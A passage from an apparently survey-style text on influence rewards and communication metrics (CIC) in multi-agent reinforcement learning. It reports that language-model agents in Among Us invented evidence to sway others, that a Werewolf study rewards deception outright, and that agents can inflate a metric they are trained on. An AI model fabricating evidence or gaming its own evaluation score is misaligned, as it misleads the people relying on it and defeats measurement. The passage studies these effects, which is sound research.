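Rewarding influence helped here even without a gate, so influence is often helpful in these cooperative tasks. The gate seems to add to the benefit, but removing it also roughly doubles the reward for influence, because a step of average quality gets a gate of about 0.5. A control with the gate fixed at 0.5 would show how much of the improvement comes from selecting helpful influence.

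Estimation errors can also cause the reward to hurt performance. When Yu and colleagues simulated ten steps instead of three, their model could no longer distinguish strong effects from weak ones. The StarCraft win rate fell to 68.2 percent, below that of agents with no influence reward.

*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) applies a similar idea to messages. One loss rewards messages that move the listener's policy away from what it would be if the message were replaced with zeros. If this were the only loss, a speaker could satisfy it by always sending the same message, the one with the largest effect, which would give a CIC of zero. A second loss therefore rewards messages that raise the best outcome the listener can expect, as estimated by a critic network. Removing the second loss lowered performance by 12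 percent. But the method also penalizes the critic for giving nearly the same value with and without messages, so training pushes it to estimate that messages matter. *SCoUT* (2026) omits the influence term and credits a sender with the change in the recipient's estimated value when the sender's message is removed from the recipient's mailbox.

In games with a known answer, researchers can reward influence toward the truth. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play Among Us, where crewmates have to identify an imposter. A speaker earns a reward when its message raises the other crewmates' belief that the real imposter is guilty, and a separate loss trains listeners to name the imposter. With both, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, although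 the speaking reward contributed relatively little.

Crewmates also sometimes invented evidence to convince the others. Their reward depended on what their listeners believed afterward, not on whether the message was true. Imposters learned from the same reward with its sign reversed, and some crewmates believed the imposters' false accusations.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) makes such deception an explicit goal in the game Werewolf. Its influence reward for wolves depends on whether good players suspect one another or avoid voting for wolves, so the reward is highest when listening harms the good players most.

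### Reading a score after training on it

If agents have learned only from task reward, a high CIC score is some evidence that messages are useful, since a listener that loses reward by following them will tend to stop. This evidence is not conclusive, as the example of two equally good landmarks showed. It is weaker still when agents are also rewarded for influence, because that reward may itself have produced the high score.

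How much weaker it becomes depends on which agent the training affects. Eccles and colleagues gave the listening loss a weight of 0.01 in the digit task. Since the L1 distance can't exceed 2, the listener can gain at most 0.02 from this loss, while a correct sum earns 1. The listener therefore has a reason to follow messages that don't affect its chance of getting the sum right, but little reason to follow messages that substantially lower it. In the 12 percent of runs that failed with this loss, a high CIC score would show only that the listener had learned to respond to messages.

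An influence reward for the speaker can raise the score without any change in the listener. In the earlier example, where the speaker sends A 80 percent of the time, it would get far more influence reward for sending the rarer B than for sending A. Training would therefore make B more common until the speaker sent both equally often, which would raise the score by about half. If the target is on the left 80 percent of the time, many of the added Bs are false.

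An agent rewarded for its score can also learn to raise it by behaving in ways that the learned message-free policy predicts badly. Refitting that policy after training, with the agents frozen, removes this particular error.

Evidence that communication is useful then has to come from something the agents did not train on. For example, Eccles and colleagues compared Treasure Hunt rewards with those of pairs that had no channel. Another test would remove the influence reward or listening loss late in training and continue with task reward alone. If the listener was responding only because of the added incentive, and responding lowers its task reward, its CIC score should fall.
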